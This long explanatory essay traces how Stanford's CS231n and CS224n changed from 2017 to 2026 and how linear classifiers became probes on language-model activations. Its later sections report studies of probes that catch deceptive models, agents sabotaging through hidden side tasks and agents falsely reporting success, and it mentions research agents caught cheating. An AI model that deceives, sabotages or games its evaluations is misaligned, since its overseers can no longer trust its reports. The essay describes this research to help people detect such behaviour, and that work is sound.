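# What Machine Learning Courses from Before the Transformer Still Teach People Who Study Language-Model Alignment

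## What the old courses taught and what alignment researchers work on

In machine learning, programs learn skills from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Between about 2011 and 2018, a handful of free online university courses taught the subject to a very large audience. Most of their lectures covered linear classifiers, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. Most of the courses were made too early to cover the transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models today. People still learn from them, including many who want to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not. It is hard to say in general how much the courses help these people, because few alignment researchers now study the networks they explain, and the ideas they use may or may not carry over.

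Three typical courses are Andrew Ng's machine learning course, CS231n and CS224n. In August 2011 Stanford announced that it would offer Ng's course and two other popular computer science courses online for free, with lectures in short interactive clips, as Beckett (2011) reported in *Free computer science courses, new teaching technology reinvent online education*. Over 100,000 people enrolled in Ng's course, according to his website. The 2017 edition of CS231n introduced deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) through computer vision. The 2017 edition of CS224n introduced it through language, and Stanford (2017) listed word vectors and recurrent networks among its main models. Neither edition could have centred on the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, when CS224n's winter term was over and CS231n's spring term was ending.

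### Supervised learning

Most of what these courses teach is supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples labelled with the right answer. According to Stanford's *Lecture 2* (2025), CIFAR-10, a practice dataset in CS231n, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A photo of a cat is therefore represented as 3,072 numbers plus a label, which is one of ten classes. The model turns the numbers into one score per class using a function that *Cs231n Linear Classification* calls the score function. A second function, the loss, measures how poorly the scores match the label.

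The 2025 lecture has a miniature version that anyone can check by hand. The image has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the classes are cat, dog and ship. For each class the model holds four weights and an offset. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the offset is 1.1, so the cat score is

0.2·56 − 0.5·231 + 0.1·24 + 2.0·2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score is 60.75. (The slide prints 61.95 for ship, which is the sum before the offset of −1.2.) If the picture shows a cat, these weights are terrible. The usual loss measures how bad they are by converting the scores to probabilities and taking −log of the probability of the correct class. The conversion, called softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The loss here is about 535, while a model that gave all three classes equal probability would have a loss of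 log 3, about 1.1. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the average loss over the training images.

The lecture notes in *Stanford CS231N* describe a three-step procedure: collect labelled data, train the model, and evaluate it on held-out images. A large enough model can get its training loss close to zero by memorizing, so only images it has never trained on give a fair estimate of how it will do on new ones.

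### Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers

A linear classifier gives every pixel its own weight, so moving the cat ten pixels to the left changes the whole calculation. A convolutional network (CNN) instead applies the same small filters at every position. Stanford's CS231n course ran a live example on its home page in 2017, with 17 layers, 3×3 filters and only about 7,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). A first-layer filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights. As the filter slides over the cat photo, its output is high wherever the patch matches its pattern, such as an edge between light fur and dark background. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges. Pooling steps in between shrink the grid, and a final layer turns what remains into ten class scores.

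A recurrent network (RNN) reads text one word at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the current word: h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t)), where x(t) is the vector for the word, W and U are weights that stay the same at every step, and f is a simple nonlinear function. When the network reaches "bank" in the sentence "I went to the river bank", anything it has kept about "river" must be in the hidden state. The LSTM, the best-known form of RNN, adds gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. Training on long texts is slow because the steps have to run in order.

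A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Each token starts with a fixed vector, so "bank" starts out the same in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". By the last layer the two vectors are very different because of attention, which the transformer uses instead of passing a hidden state from one token to the next. At each layer the model computes a query vector for "bank", and a key and a value vector for "bank" and every token before it. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, applies softmax to get weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the value vectors. If "river" has a weight of 0.7, its value vector gets most of the weight in the sum. A small network then processes each token's vector separately.

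Both operations add their output to the token's vector. After any number of layers, the vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it. The numbers that a network computes for a given input, in the residual stream or elsewhere, are its activations.

### How a language model is made

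Pretraining fits a transformer to predict text. Given "I went to the river", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is −log of the probability it assigned to "bank". This is the same loss as in the cat photo example, with tens of thousands of classes instead of ten, and nobody has to write labels because the next token is the label. The result is a base model, which will probably continue the story if a user types in the river sentence.

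Post-training turns the base model into one that replies. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes the methods by what each teaches. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers and teaches form. Preference tuning trains on comparisons between better and worse answers and teaches taste, using a judge that is itself learned from data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them (by running a unit test, for instance), and training makes the answers that passed more probable.

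Companies mostly keep the details of their strongest models secret, so a fully open model is a better illustration. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and intermediate versions for every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used another 100 billion, chosen to strengthen areas such as code and mathematics, and a short stage on long documents followed. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training, and cost roughly $2.75 million.

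### What alignment researchers do in a week

Much of the technical work on language models falls under interpretability, training experiments or evaluations, and many projects mix them.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between input and output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, as an attempt to specify a network's computation completely, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025), however, calls the goal of complete reverse engineering "basically doomed" and argues for partial understanding that is good enough to catch a model lying or diagnose an unexpected failure.

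Nanda's guide also describes how quickly the work moves. In one beginner's exercise, a language model writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The researcher runs them through a small model, records the residual stream at the middle layer, and subtracts the sad average from the happy average. Adding the difference back into the residual stream while the model generates text should make the text happier, and another model can rate whether it does. The exercise requires no model training, so a researcher can run dozens of such experiments in a week. Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes and changing approach after two hours without learning anything. He also advises researchers to try to disprove a hunch once they have one, because feeling convinced is poor evidence, and to drop the project by default after a one- or two-week sprint. Larger studies do the same kind of work on a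 schedule. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions, three of them stage by stage, to find out how post-training changes the way models read out what they represent.

In training experiments, researchers change how a model learns and then measure the effect on its behaviour. These experiments are slower, and part of the skill is avoiding them. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Perez recommends trying an idea first by sending 10 to 100 chat messages, then by putting worked examples in the prompt, then by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Fine-tuning comes next, and reinforcement learning is "generally a last resort". When researchers do train models, they start a run in the evening, read the results in the morning, decide what to change, build it and start again. Perez advises keeping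 frequent runs under about 16 hours so that this loop fits in a day. Once a week, the researcher takes the results to a supervisor, ideally with more than they have time to discuss.

Evaluations measure whether a model shows some behaviour, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's false belief. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, illustrates what goes into one. A rule can score an answer by matching it against a fixed string, another language model can grade free text, or the grade can apply to a whole conversation. The paper's jailbreak tests disguise harmful requests in three different ways, so that a model cannot do well by resisting only one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also keep one benchmark hidden throughout development, much as CS231n keeps its 10,000 test images out of training. People who build evaluations spend their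 week making choices like these and reading transcripts to check whether the score reflects the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

AI agents have begun to change all of this. *What is it like doing AI safety work*, an older set of interviews, reports that Perez spends about a month brainstorming before a project starts. By February 2026 the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, whom Willison (2026) quotes, could get a first answer to a research question from a coding agent and a few days of computing time. Chen and colleagues let teams of five agents propose, train and test fixes for ten alignment failures, for up to 48 hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, against 20% for the proposals of six experienced researchers. The comparison favors the agents because they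 could revise their methods while the humans could not, and because their result is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Anthropic also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, so researchers now spend some of their week supervising agents. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* explains how the alignment team at the organization Arcadia Impact analyses the logs of its automated runs to classify how they go wrong.

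### How a lesson can transfer or fail

A lesson from an old course transfers if it is still useful for work on language models. It can transfer in three ways or fail to transfer in three ways, and each way requires different evidence.

| Outcome | Meaning | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer: a fact still holds | A statement about data, training or networks is true of language models too | A measurement on a language model, or a proof that never depended on the architecture |
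| Transfer: a method still works | The same procedure, adjusted in its details, does a useful job on a language model | Someone applies it there and it does at least as well as simpler alternatives |
| Transfer: a habit of checking still protects | A precaution still catches researchers' mistakes | Cases where the check exposed an error, or where skipping it let one through |
| Failure: the object has disappeared | The lesson is about a component or task that language models do not have | The design of current models |
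| Failure: the conditions have changed | The lesson was right, but it depended on something that is now different, such as the amount of data | It holds in the old setting and breaks in the new one |
| Failure: the claim was wrong | The lesson was never true, even of the networks it described | Later tests on those older networks |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, because in both cases the lesson gives bad results on a language model. They can be told apart by checking whether the lesson held for the older networks. The difference matters in practice because old conditions can return. A researcher who trains a small classifier on a few thousand labelled examples is working at the scale the courses were designed for, even if the examples come from inside a very large model. Lessons that were right at that scale can apply again there, unlike lessons that were always wrong.

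One unit of a course can also appear in several rows, as Verma's opinion of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning shows. Verma still calls it the right place to learn why a policy gradient, the basic update rule for training from rewards, points in the direction it does. But the book assumes an agent that takes thousands of small steps in a simulator that is easy to reset, and Verma found no help in it when a language model's training run collapsed partway through a search task.

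## How two Stanford courses changed between 2017 and 2026

Stanford's online schedules for CS224n and CS231n show which parts of the 2017 courses still had a lecture in 2026. CS224n, the language course, dropped most of the second half of its 2017 schedule. CS231n, the vision course, kept much more, and its first five lectures cover nearly the same topics in the same order.

### The language course

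Stanford's *Schedule and Syllabus* for CS224n in Winter 2017 lists 18 lectures and does not mention the transformer. Four lectures covered recurrent networks, machine translation or both, and several others each covered a single task, such as dependency parsing or coreference resolution. Dependency parsing identifies which word in a sentence modifies which, such as "river" modifying "bank" in "the river bank". Coreference resolution identifies which words refer to the same thing, such as "Maria" and a later "she". Another lecture covered tree-shaped networks, which combine word vectors step by step along the grammatical structure of a sentence.

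The table compares that edition with the Winter 2023 and Winter 2026 editions. It counts regular Tuesday and Thursday lectures, including guest lectures.

| Topic | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All lectures | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Word vectors | 2 | 2, one shared | 1 |
| Neural networks and backpropagation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent networks and translation | 4 | 2 | 1, shared with language models |
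| Dependency parsing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Convolutional and tree-shaped networks | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Question answering | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coreference | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Transformers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pretraining | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Post-training | 0 | 1, shared with prompting | 1 |
| Agents | 0 | 0 | 1, shared with tool use and retrieval |
| Reasoning | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Default final project | Assignment 4 | Small BERT | Small GPT-2 |

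The Winter 2023 course began six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and still had lectures on most of the old tasks. By 2026, it no longer had lectures on those tasks.

The lecture on recurrent networks has almost the same title as in 2017, but it now seems to teach them mainly as the thing that transformers improved on. In 2023 its reading list included a blog post called "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks" and a guide to LSTMs. The 2026 list has only four readings. Three are about vanishing gradients, a problem that makes it hard for recurrent networks to learn from distant words, and the fourth is the paper that introduced the transformer.

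The projects changed later than the lectures. In 2021 the default project at Stanford was still question answering. By 2023 students were building a small version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. Some time after Spring 2024 the instructors replaced it with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2 is old for a 2026 course, but it is small enough for a student to build and, unlike BERT, it predicts the next token, as current language models do.

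The new lectures cover techniques that alignment researchers use but spend little time on how those techniques fail. *Post-training* (Yang, 2026) allots 25 of its 75 planned minutes to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from human preferences gets 20 minutes, fine-tuning on instructions gets 15, and the limitations of reinforcement learning and reward models get five. In CS336, a separate Stanford course on building language models, one assignment is to train models to reason through math problems with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Safety training is an optional extra there.

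### How long the changes took

New architectures reached CS224n about as fast as a yearly course allows. Stanford's *Schedule and Syllabus* for 2018 lists a lecture on transformers and convolutional networks on February 22, eight months after the transformer paper. The 2019 course had a lecture on pretraining, four months after BERT, and a guest lecture on transformers by two researchers, including the transformer paper's first author, Ashish Vaswani. The 2020 course had BERT's lead author, Jacob Devlin, as a guest and ended with a lecture on analysis and interpretability.

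CS224n had no lecture on learning from human feedback in Winter 2021 but had one by February 2023. Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* traces the method to a 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences and to InstructGPT in 2022. The February 2023 date is more than three years after the first paper but only about a year after InstructGPT, so the instructors seem to have waited until the method produced a widely known system. They added DPO faster. It came out as a preprint in May 2023 and was on the reading list the following February. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning and described in January 2025, was on the list by February 2026.

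Stanford took much longer to drop old topics. In Spring 2024, almost seven years after the transformer paper, it still had lectures on dependency parsing, recurrent translation models, and convolutional and tree-shaped networks. The lecture on convolutional and tree-shaped networks was missing in 2021, was back in 2023, was missing again in Winter 2024, and returned that spring.

### The vision course

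Stanford's *Schedule and Syllabus* (2017) for CS231n begins with an introduction to computer vision, followed by one lecture each on linear classifiers, loss functions and optimization, backpropagation, and convolutional networks. The 2026 *Schedule* follows the same sequence but covers regularization more explicitly.

The first assignment has barely changed either. In 2017 students built a nearest-neighbour classifier (which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images), two kinds of linear classifier, and a two-layer network. In 2026 students build the nearest-neighbour classifier, one kind of linear classifier and the two-layer network, then go on to image features, deeper networks and optimizers (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*).

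The missing linear classifier used the SVM (support vector machine) loss. This loss is zero once the correct class's score exceeds every other score by a fixed margin, whereas the softmax loss keeps falling as the lead grows. In 2022 Stanford listed both losses for the lecture on linear classifiers, and Stanford's *Schedule* for 2024 repeats that description word for word. The *Schedule* for 2025 lists only softmax but leaves the rest of the description unchanged.

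The later lectures changed more. By 2023, Stanford's *Schedule* listed lectures on transformers, video, 3D vision, and self-supervised learning (training on images without human labels). In 2024 the course dropped its separate lecture on training neural networks and hosted a guest lecture by two developers of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which the company had announced three months earlier. The 2025 edition added lectures on distributed training and on vision and language, and gave generative models two lectures instead of one. To make room, the course now covers object detection, image segmentation, and the visualization of what networks have learned in a single lecture.

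Only one lecture title in the vision course changed in substance between 2025 and 2026, when a guest lecture on world modeling replaced the lecture on robot learning, the last one to list deep reinforcement learning. In winter 2026, CS224n had two lectures on reasoning, with reinforcement learning papers among the readings. Judging by the lecture descriptions, students would have learned reinforcement learning in the vision course in 2017 and in the language course in 2026.

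The University of Illinois' *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2026) is organized similarly. Its topic list starts with linear classifiers, multi-layer networks, backpropagation and convolutional networks, and ends with large language models and vision-language models.

### Counting the changes

To measure this change, we can sort the 2017 lectures into three groups by main topic. A lecture is kept if its topic still has a comparable lecture in 2026, shortened if its topic has lost a lecture or survives only as part of a lecture on something broader, and dropped if no regular lecture covers its topic, even if a Friday tutorial does. Each 2026 lecture can be matched to only one 2017 lecture, so when two lectures on word vectors become one, we count one as kept and the other as shortened. A dropped lecture counts as fully replaced and a shortened one as half replaced. Dividing the total by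 nine years gives the yearly rate.

| Part of the 2017 course | Lectures | Kept | Shortened | Dropped | Replaced by 2026 | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CS224n, first half | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 39% | 4.3% |
| CS224n, second half | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 72% | 8.0% |
| CS231n, first half | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 25% | 2.8% |
| CS231n, second half | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 44% | 4.9% |

CS224n dropped seven topics: dependency parsing, TensorFlow (a programming library), speech, convolutional networks, tree-shaped networks, coreference and question answering. CS231n dropped its lecture on deep learning software, a guest lecture on efficient hardware, and deep reinforcement learning. The CS231n count leaves out a closing session of student talks.

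In both courses the second half changed almost twice as fast as the first. Some of the classifications behind this result are debatable. The one "kept" lecture in the second half of CS224n is a closing lecture on open problems in the field, and those problems are different now. Counting both of the 2017 closing lectures as dropped would raise the second-half figure from 72% to 89%. Counting the software lectures as kept, because Friday tutorials now cover PyTorch, the library that replaced TensorFlow, would lower the first-half figures to 28% and 13%. Either change would make the difference between the halves larger.

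In both courses, the 2026 lectures whose main topic appears in no 2017 lecture title are mostly the later ones. In CS224n, they make up four of the first nine lectures and nine of the last ten. In CS231n, they make up one of the first nine and seven of the last nine.

The yearly rates are averages of changes that came in bursts. Of the seven topics that CS224n dropped, five still had a lecture or part of one in Winter 2023. Up to then, the course appeared to have grown mostly by squeezing old topics together, but it dropped those five over the next three years.

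### Who teaches the course

A comparison of the Winter and Spring 2024 editions of CS224n, which different people taught, suggests why the early lectures are so stable. Both opening lectures, titled *Introduction and Word Vectors* (Yang and Hashimoto, 2024; Manning, 2024), follow the same plan, down to the minutes for each part. The first ten lectures of the two editions have nearly identical titles in the same order, from word vectors to post-training. After that, the only title they share is "Benchmarking and Evaluation". The winter students had question answering, code generation and a guest lecture on security and privacy, while the spring students had reasoning and agents, a brain-computer interface for speech, and the returning lecture on convolutional and tree-shaped networks.

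Part of the explanation is that instructors inherit slides. According to the Winter 2024 page, Manning created the original versions of all the slides, except where noted. The basics also have to come early because the rest of the course depends on them. An instructor can replace a late lecture without changing the others, and guests tend to talk about their current work.

Economists have found that instructors matter in much the same way across American universities. Biasi and Ma (2022), in *The Education-Innovation Gap*, compared 1.7 million syllabuses from 1998 to 2018 with 20 million journal articles. They represented each document by how often it used terms from a long list of knowledge terms, with more weight on terms that set a document apart. They then calculated how similar each syllabus was to old and to recent articles, using cutoffs that depended on how quickly each field moves:

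gap = average similarity to older articles ÷ average similarity to recent articles

A computer science course that taught Visual Basic in 2020 would have a larger gap than one that taught Julia, a newer programming language. Teaching a classic topic adds little to the gap, because terms that appear in many syllabuses get a low weight. So a course full of lectures like those in the first half of CS231n could still have a small gap.

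The difference between a course at the 25th percentile of the gap and one at the 75th was equivalent to replacing about 70% of the content. Biasi and Ma also found that instructors very rarely update their syllabuses, and that a course's gap stays stable until a new instructor takes over, then drops significantly. CS224n fits this only partly. Most of the remaining old tasks disappeared between Manning's Spring 2024 edition and the one Diyi Yang and Yejin Choi taught in 2026. But Yang had also co-taught the Winter 2024 edition, which kept dependency parsing, so a change of instructor was not enough by itself.

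There is some evidence that newer course content helps students. *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success* (Biasi and Ma, 2025) studied seven Texas public universities where students could see the previous term's syllabus when they enrolled, but not the updated one, so the updates reached students who had not chosen them. An increase of one standard deviation in how close a student's courses were to recent research raised the probability of graduating by 4%, and earnings four to six years after graduation by 7%. These results cover all fields, though, and graduation and pay are weak measures of whether someone can design a good experiment on a language model. The syllabuses also end in 2022, before most courses had to respond to ChatGPT.

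### Rules on AI-written work

The two Stanford courses have responded differently to AI that can do the homework. CS224n's page had no policy on AI tools in Winter 2023. Since Winter 2024, the course has let students collaborate with tools such as ChatGPT but has forbidden them to ask for answers directly or have AI do a substantial part of an assignment. That distinction seems hard to enforce, especially since the 2026 course has no exam and bases 97% of the grade on assignments and the final project.

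CS231n is stricter about AI tools. Its 2026 collaboration policy forbids looking at code from them and ends with "Do not submit AI-generated responses". An in-class midterm accounts for 20% of the grade. Near the start of the course, Li and colleagues showed a slide with the words "Vibe Coding??" and "CS231n Assignments??". Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model and accepting the code it writes without reading it closely. The slide also refers to a 2017 episode of *Silicon Valley* about an app that tells hot dogs from everything else, presumably because an AI model can now write such a program in minutes.

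The instructors assign coding exercises to give students hands-on experience with "gritty implementation details". That is a reasonable aim for alignment researchers too, who increasingly have to judge code that agents wrote, but the course materials don't test whether writing a classifier by hand makes people better at judging code. The University of Washington's 2026 deep learning course included a session on coding agents, so some students now learn to use these tools in class.

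### What the schedules leave out

These schedules are an unreliable guide to which topics are useful. Convolutional and tree-shaped networks left CS224n and returned twice between 2021 and 2024, and their value to a student surely did not change that often. Dependency parsing no longer has its own lecture, but a researcher who wants to know whether a language model represents grammar still needs to know what a parse is.

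Topics can also survive out of habit. CS231n's first assignment included a nearest-neighbour classifier in 2017 and still does, although comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognize a cat. It may be a good first exercise because it is easy to build and makes the need for held-out images obvious, but it may also have stayed because the exercise already existed.

Lecture titles also don't show everything a course covered. *Introduction and the History of NLP* (Yang and Choi, 2026) sets aside 65 minutes for the history of the field, which may have included some of the tasks without a lecture. The opening slides for CS224n (Stanford, 2025) still listed the goal "Basics first", meaning word vectors, feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and attention.

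People who learn CS224n from recorded lectures get an older course than Stanford's own students do. The course's 2026 page links to videos from five earlier editions, the newest from Spring 2024. Someone who watches those videos to prepare for alignment research will still spend one lecture on dependency parsing and another on translation with recurrent networks.

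## Linear classifiers: from labelling images to reading a model's activations

In the first assignment of the vision course, students build a linear classifier for small photos. It is bad at recognizing cats, and nobody would use one for that now. Alignment researchers train the same kind of classifier on a language model's activations instead of pixels, and it is one of their more useful tools.

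### From pixels to activations

One line of notation covers the calculation behind the cat, dog and ship scores:

s = Wx + b

In this notation x is the input, W holds the weights (10 rows and 3,072 columns for CIFAR-10) and b holds the offsets. If y is the correct class, softmax and the −log loss, whose usual name is cross-entropy, are:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), loss = −log p(y)

Training usually includes L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. In Stanford CS231n's *Assignment 1*, students learn to split the data into training, validation and test sets, and they use the validation images to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty.

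With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters, and softmax simplifies to logistic regression:

p = σ(w·x + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w is one class's weights minus the other's, and b is the difference between their offsets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this formula to estimate the probability that a language model is being deceptive, with an activation vector h in place of x. A real h has thousands of numbers. Suppose it has three, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and that training has produced w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and b = −1.5. Then

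w·h + b = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1,

and σ(1.1) is about 0.75. If the label is "deceptive", the loss is −log 0.75, about 0.29. If the label is "honest", it is −log 0.25, about 1.39. This is a linear probe. The language model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only w and b.

An even simpler version, the mass-mean probe, needs no training loop. The researcher averages the activations for deceptive examples, subtracts the average for honest ones, and uses the result as w. Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts uses the same subtraction, but here the researcher only measures activations along the direction instead of adding it back to change the model's behaviour.

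### Probes in image networks

The idea comes from work on convolutional networks, which the old courses covered. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate softmax classifier, called a probe, to the output of each layer. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe should measure the network without influencing it. On ResNet-50, an image network, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at nearly every block, although the training loss is computed only from the final output.

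A layer cannot add information about the photo that was not in its input, but it can make that information easier to read out. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the same file as raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person would recognize the lion only from the picture. A probe measures how easy information is to read out, which is a good reason to keep it linear. A sufficiently powerful classifier could recognize the lion even from the bytes, so we would learn little about the layer from its accuracy.

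### Results on language models

A probe on a language model requires some choices that the photo classifier did not. Every token has its own activation vector at every layer, so researchers have to choose a layer and decide which tokens to read or how to combine them. They also have to set a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, and recall is the share of harmful cases that do. Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

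In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research tested linear probes on strategic deception. For one probe, described in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), they put the same true scientific statements after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at each token of the statement except the last five. They trained another probe on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie or to tell the truth. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained on contrasting instructions reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training data.

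That same year Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They tested how well each method detected harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Some of the 4,046 training examples were wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Others contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting its words. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training data.

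Smith and colleagues found that an ordinary linear probe did better on the new data than the SAE probes, with an AUROC of 0.999. They had expected the SAEs to have an advantage, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less able to pick up accidental patterns. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set, and probes on about 20 features could fit it but did clearly worse on the new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports something similar. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these results.

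A probe that works on a few thousand short prompts may still fail in a product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe averaged a linear score over all tokens. It flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts and missed 13.69% of short attack requests. It missed 99.13% of attack requests that appeared alongside a large amount of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

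Averaging explains most of this. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1, as it would be without the attack. Taking the highest running average instead fixes that problem but causes false alarms. The linear probe then missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

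Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that passes each token through a small network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Without training on long prompts, which would have cost 22 times as much, the probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. It missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts gave an overall error of 2.04%, against 2.64% for the probe, but cost more than 10,000 times as much. The cheapest good solution used the probe for the clear cases and the language model for the uncertain 8% or so. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

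Probes have since become competitive at monitoring agents too. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 labelled transcripts and trained probes to detect statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. They tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On the largest Qwen3.5 model, at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3, a language model that read the transcript without the agent's private reasoning. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points.

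That probe was more complicated than a plain logistic regression. On most of the large models, simple and complex probes differed in AUROC by at most 0.05, but on agents running on Kimi K3 the linear probes scored 0.89 and the best probes 0.98. In another test, on eight models trained to hide a goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a probe with the model's own probabilities of admitting or denying that it had lied. The probe did no better, with a median AUROC of about 0.91 for both methods.

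### If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful

A 1% false-positive rate sounds low, but harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a company monitors a million of them. There are 100 harmful conversations and 999,900 harmless ones. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate produces 9,999 false alarms. Even if it catches all 100 harmful conversations, only about 1% of its alarms are right. In general,

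share of alarms that are right = r·q / (r·q + f·(1 − q)),

where r is recall, f the false-positive rate and q the share of conversations that are harmful.

The table applies the formula to the error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured on short prompts. The last column is approximate because the base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption and the measured rates are rounded.

| Classifier | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | Caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
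| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of linear scores | 1.05% | 13.69% | 86 | 10,499 | 0.8% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |
| Probe design found by automated search | 0.1% | 9.74% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 8.58% | 91 | 3,000 | 3.0% |

Reducing false positives matters far more here than catching a few more attacks, so Kramár and colleagues weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose thresholds.

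The AUROC doesn't show this problem, because it averages over all thresholds and a company could only tolerate the strictest ones. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for agents that falsely report success had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. There were only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is seven runs, and these figures could easily change with more data. The false-positive rate was also per turn, so if errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations.

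A probe with a 1% false-positive rate would be a terrible basis for automatically banning users, but it is still quite a good way to choose which conversations to check with a stronger, more expensive model. In the example above, that model would have to read about 10,000 conversations instead of a million.

### The old warnings: leakage, shift and correlated labels

CS231n students learn not to let test images influence training, and the same rule holds for probes. Test data can leak into training by accident more easily with conversations than with photos, for instance if one turn of a conversation is in the training set and the next is in the test set. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between their training, validation and test data. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and picked the one with the lowest validation loss. Another starting point often did much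 better on the test data, but reporting that one would have been leakage. Hollinsworth and colleagues were less strict about thresholds, which they set for a 1% false-positive rate using the harmless steps in the test itself, so the actual rate could be higher in deployment.

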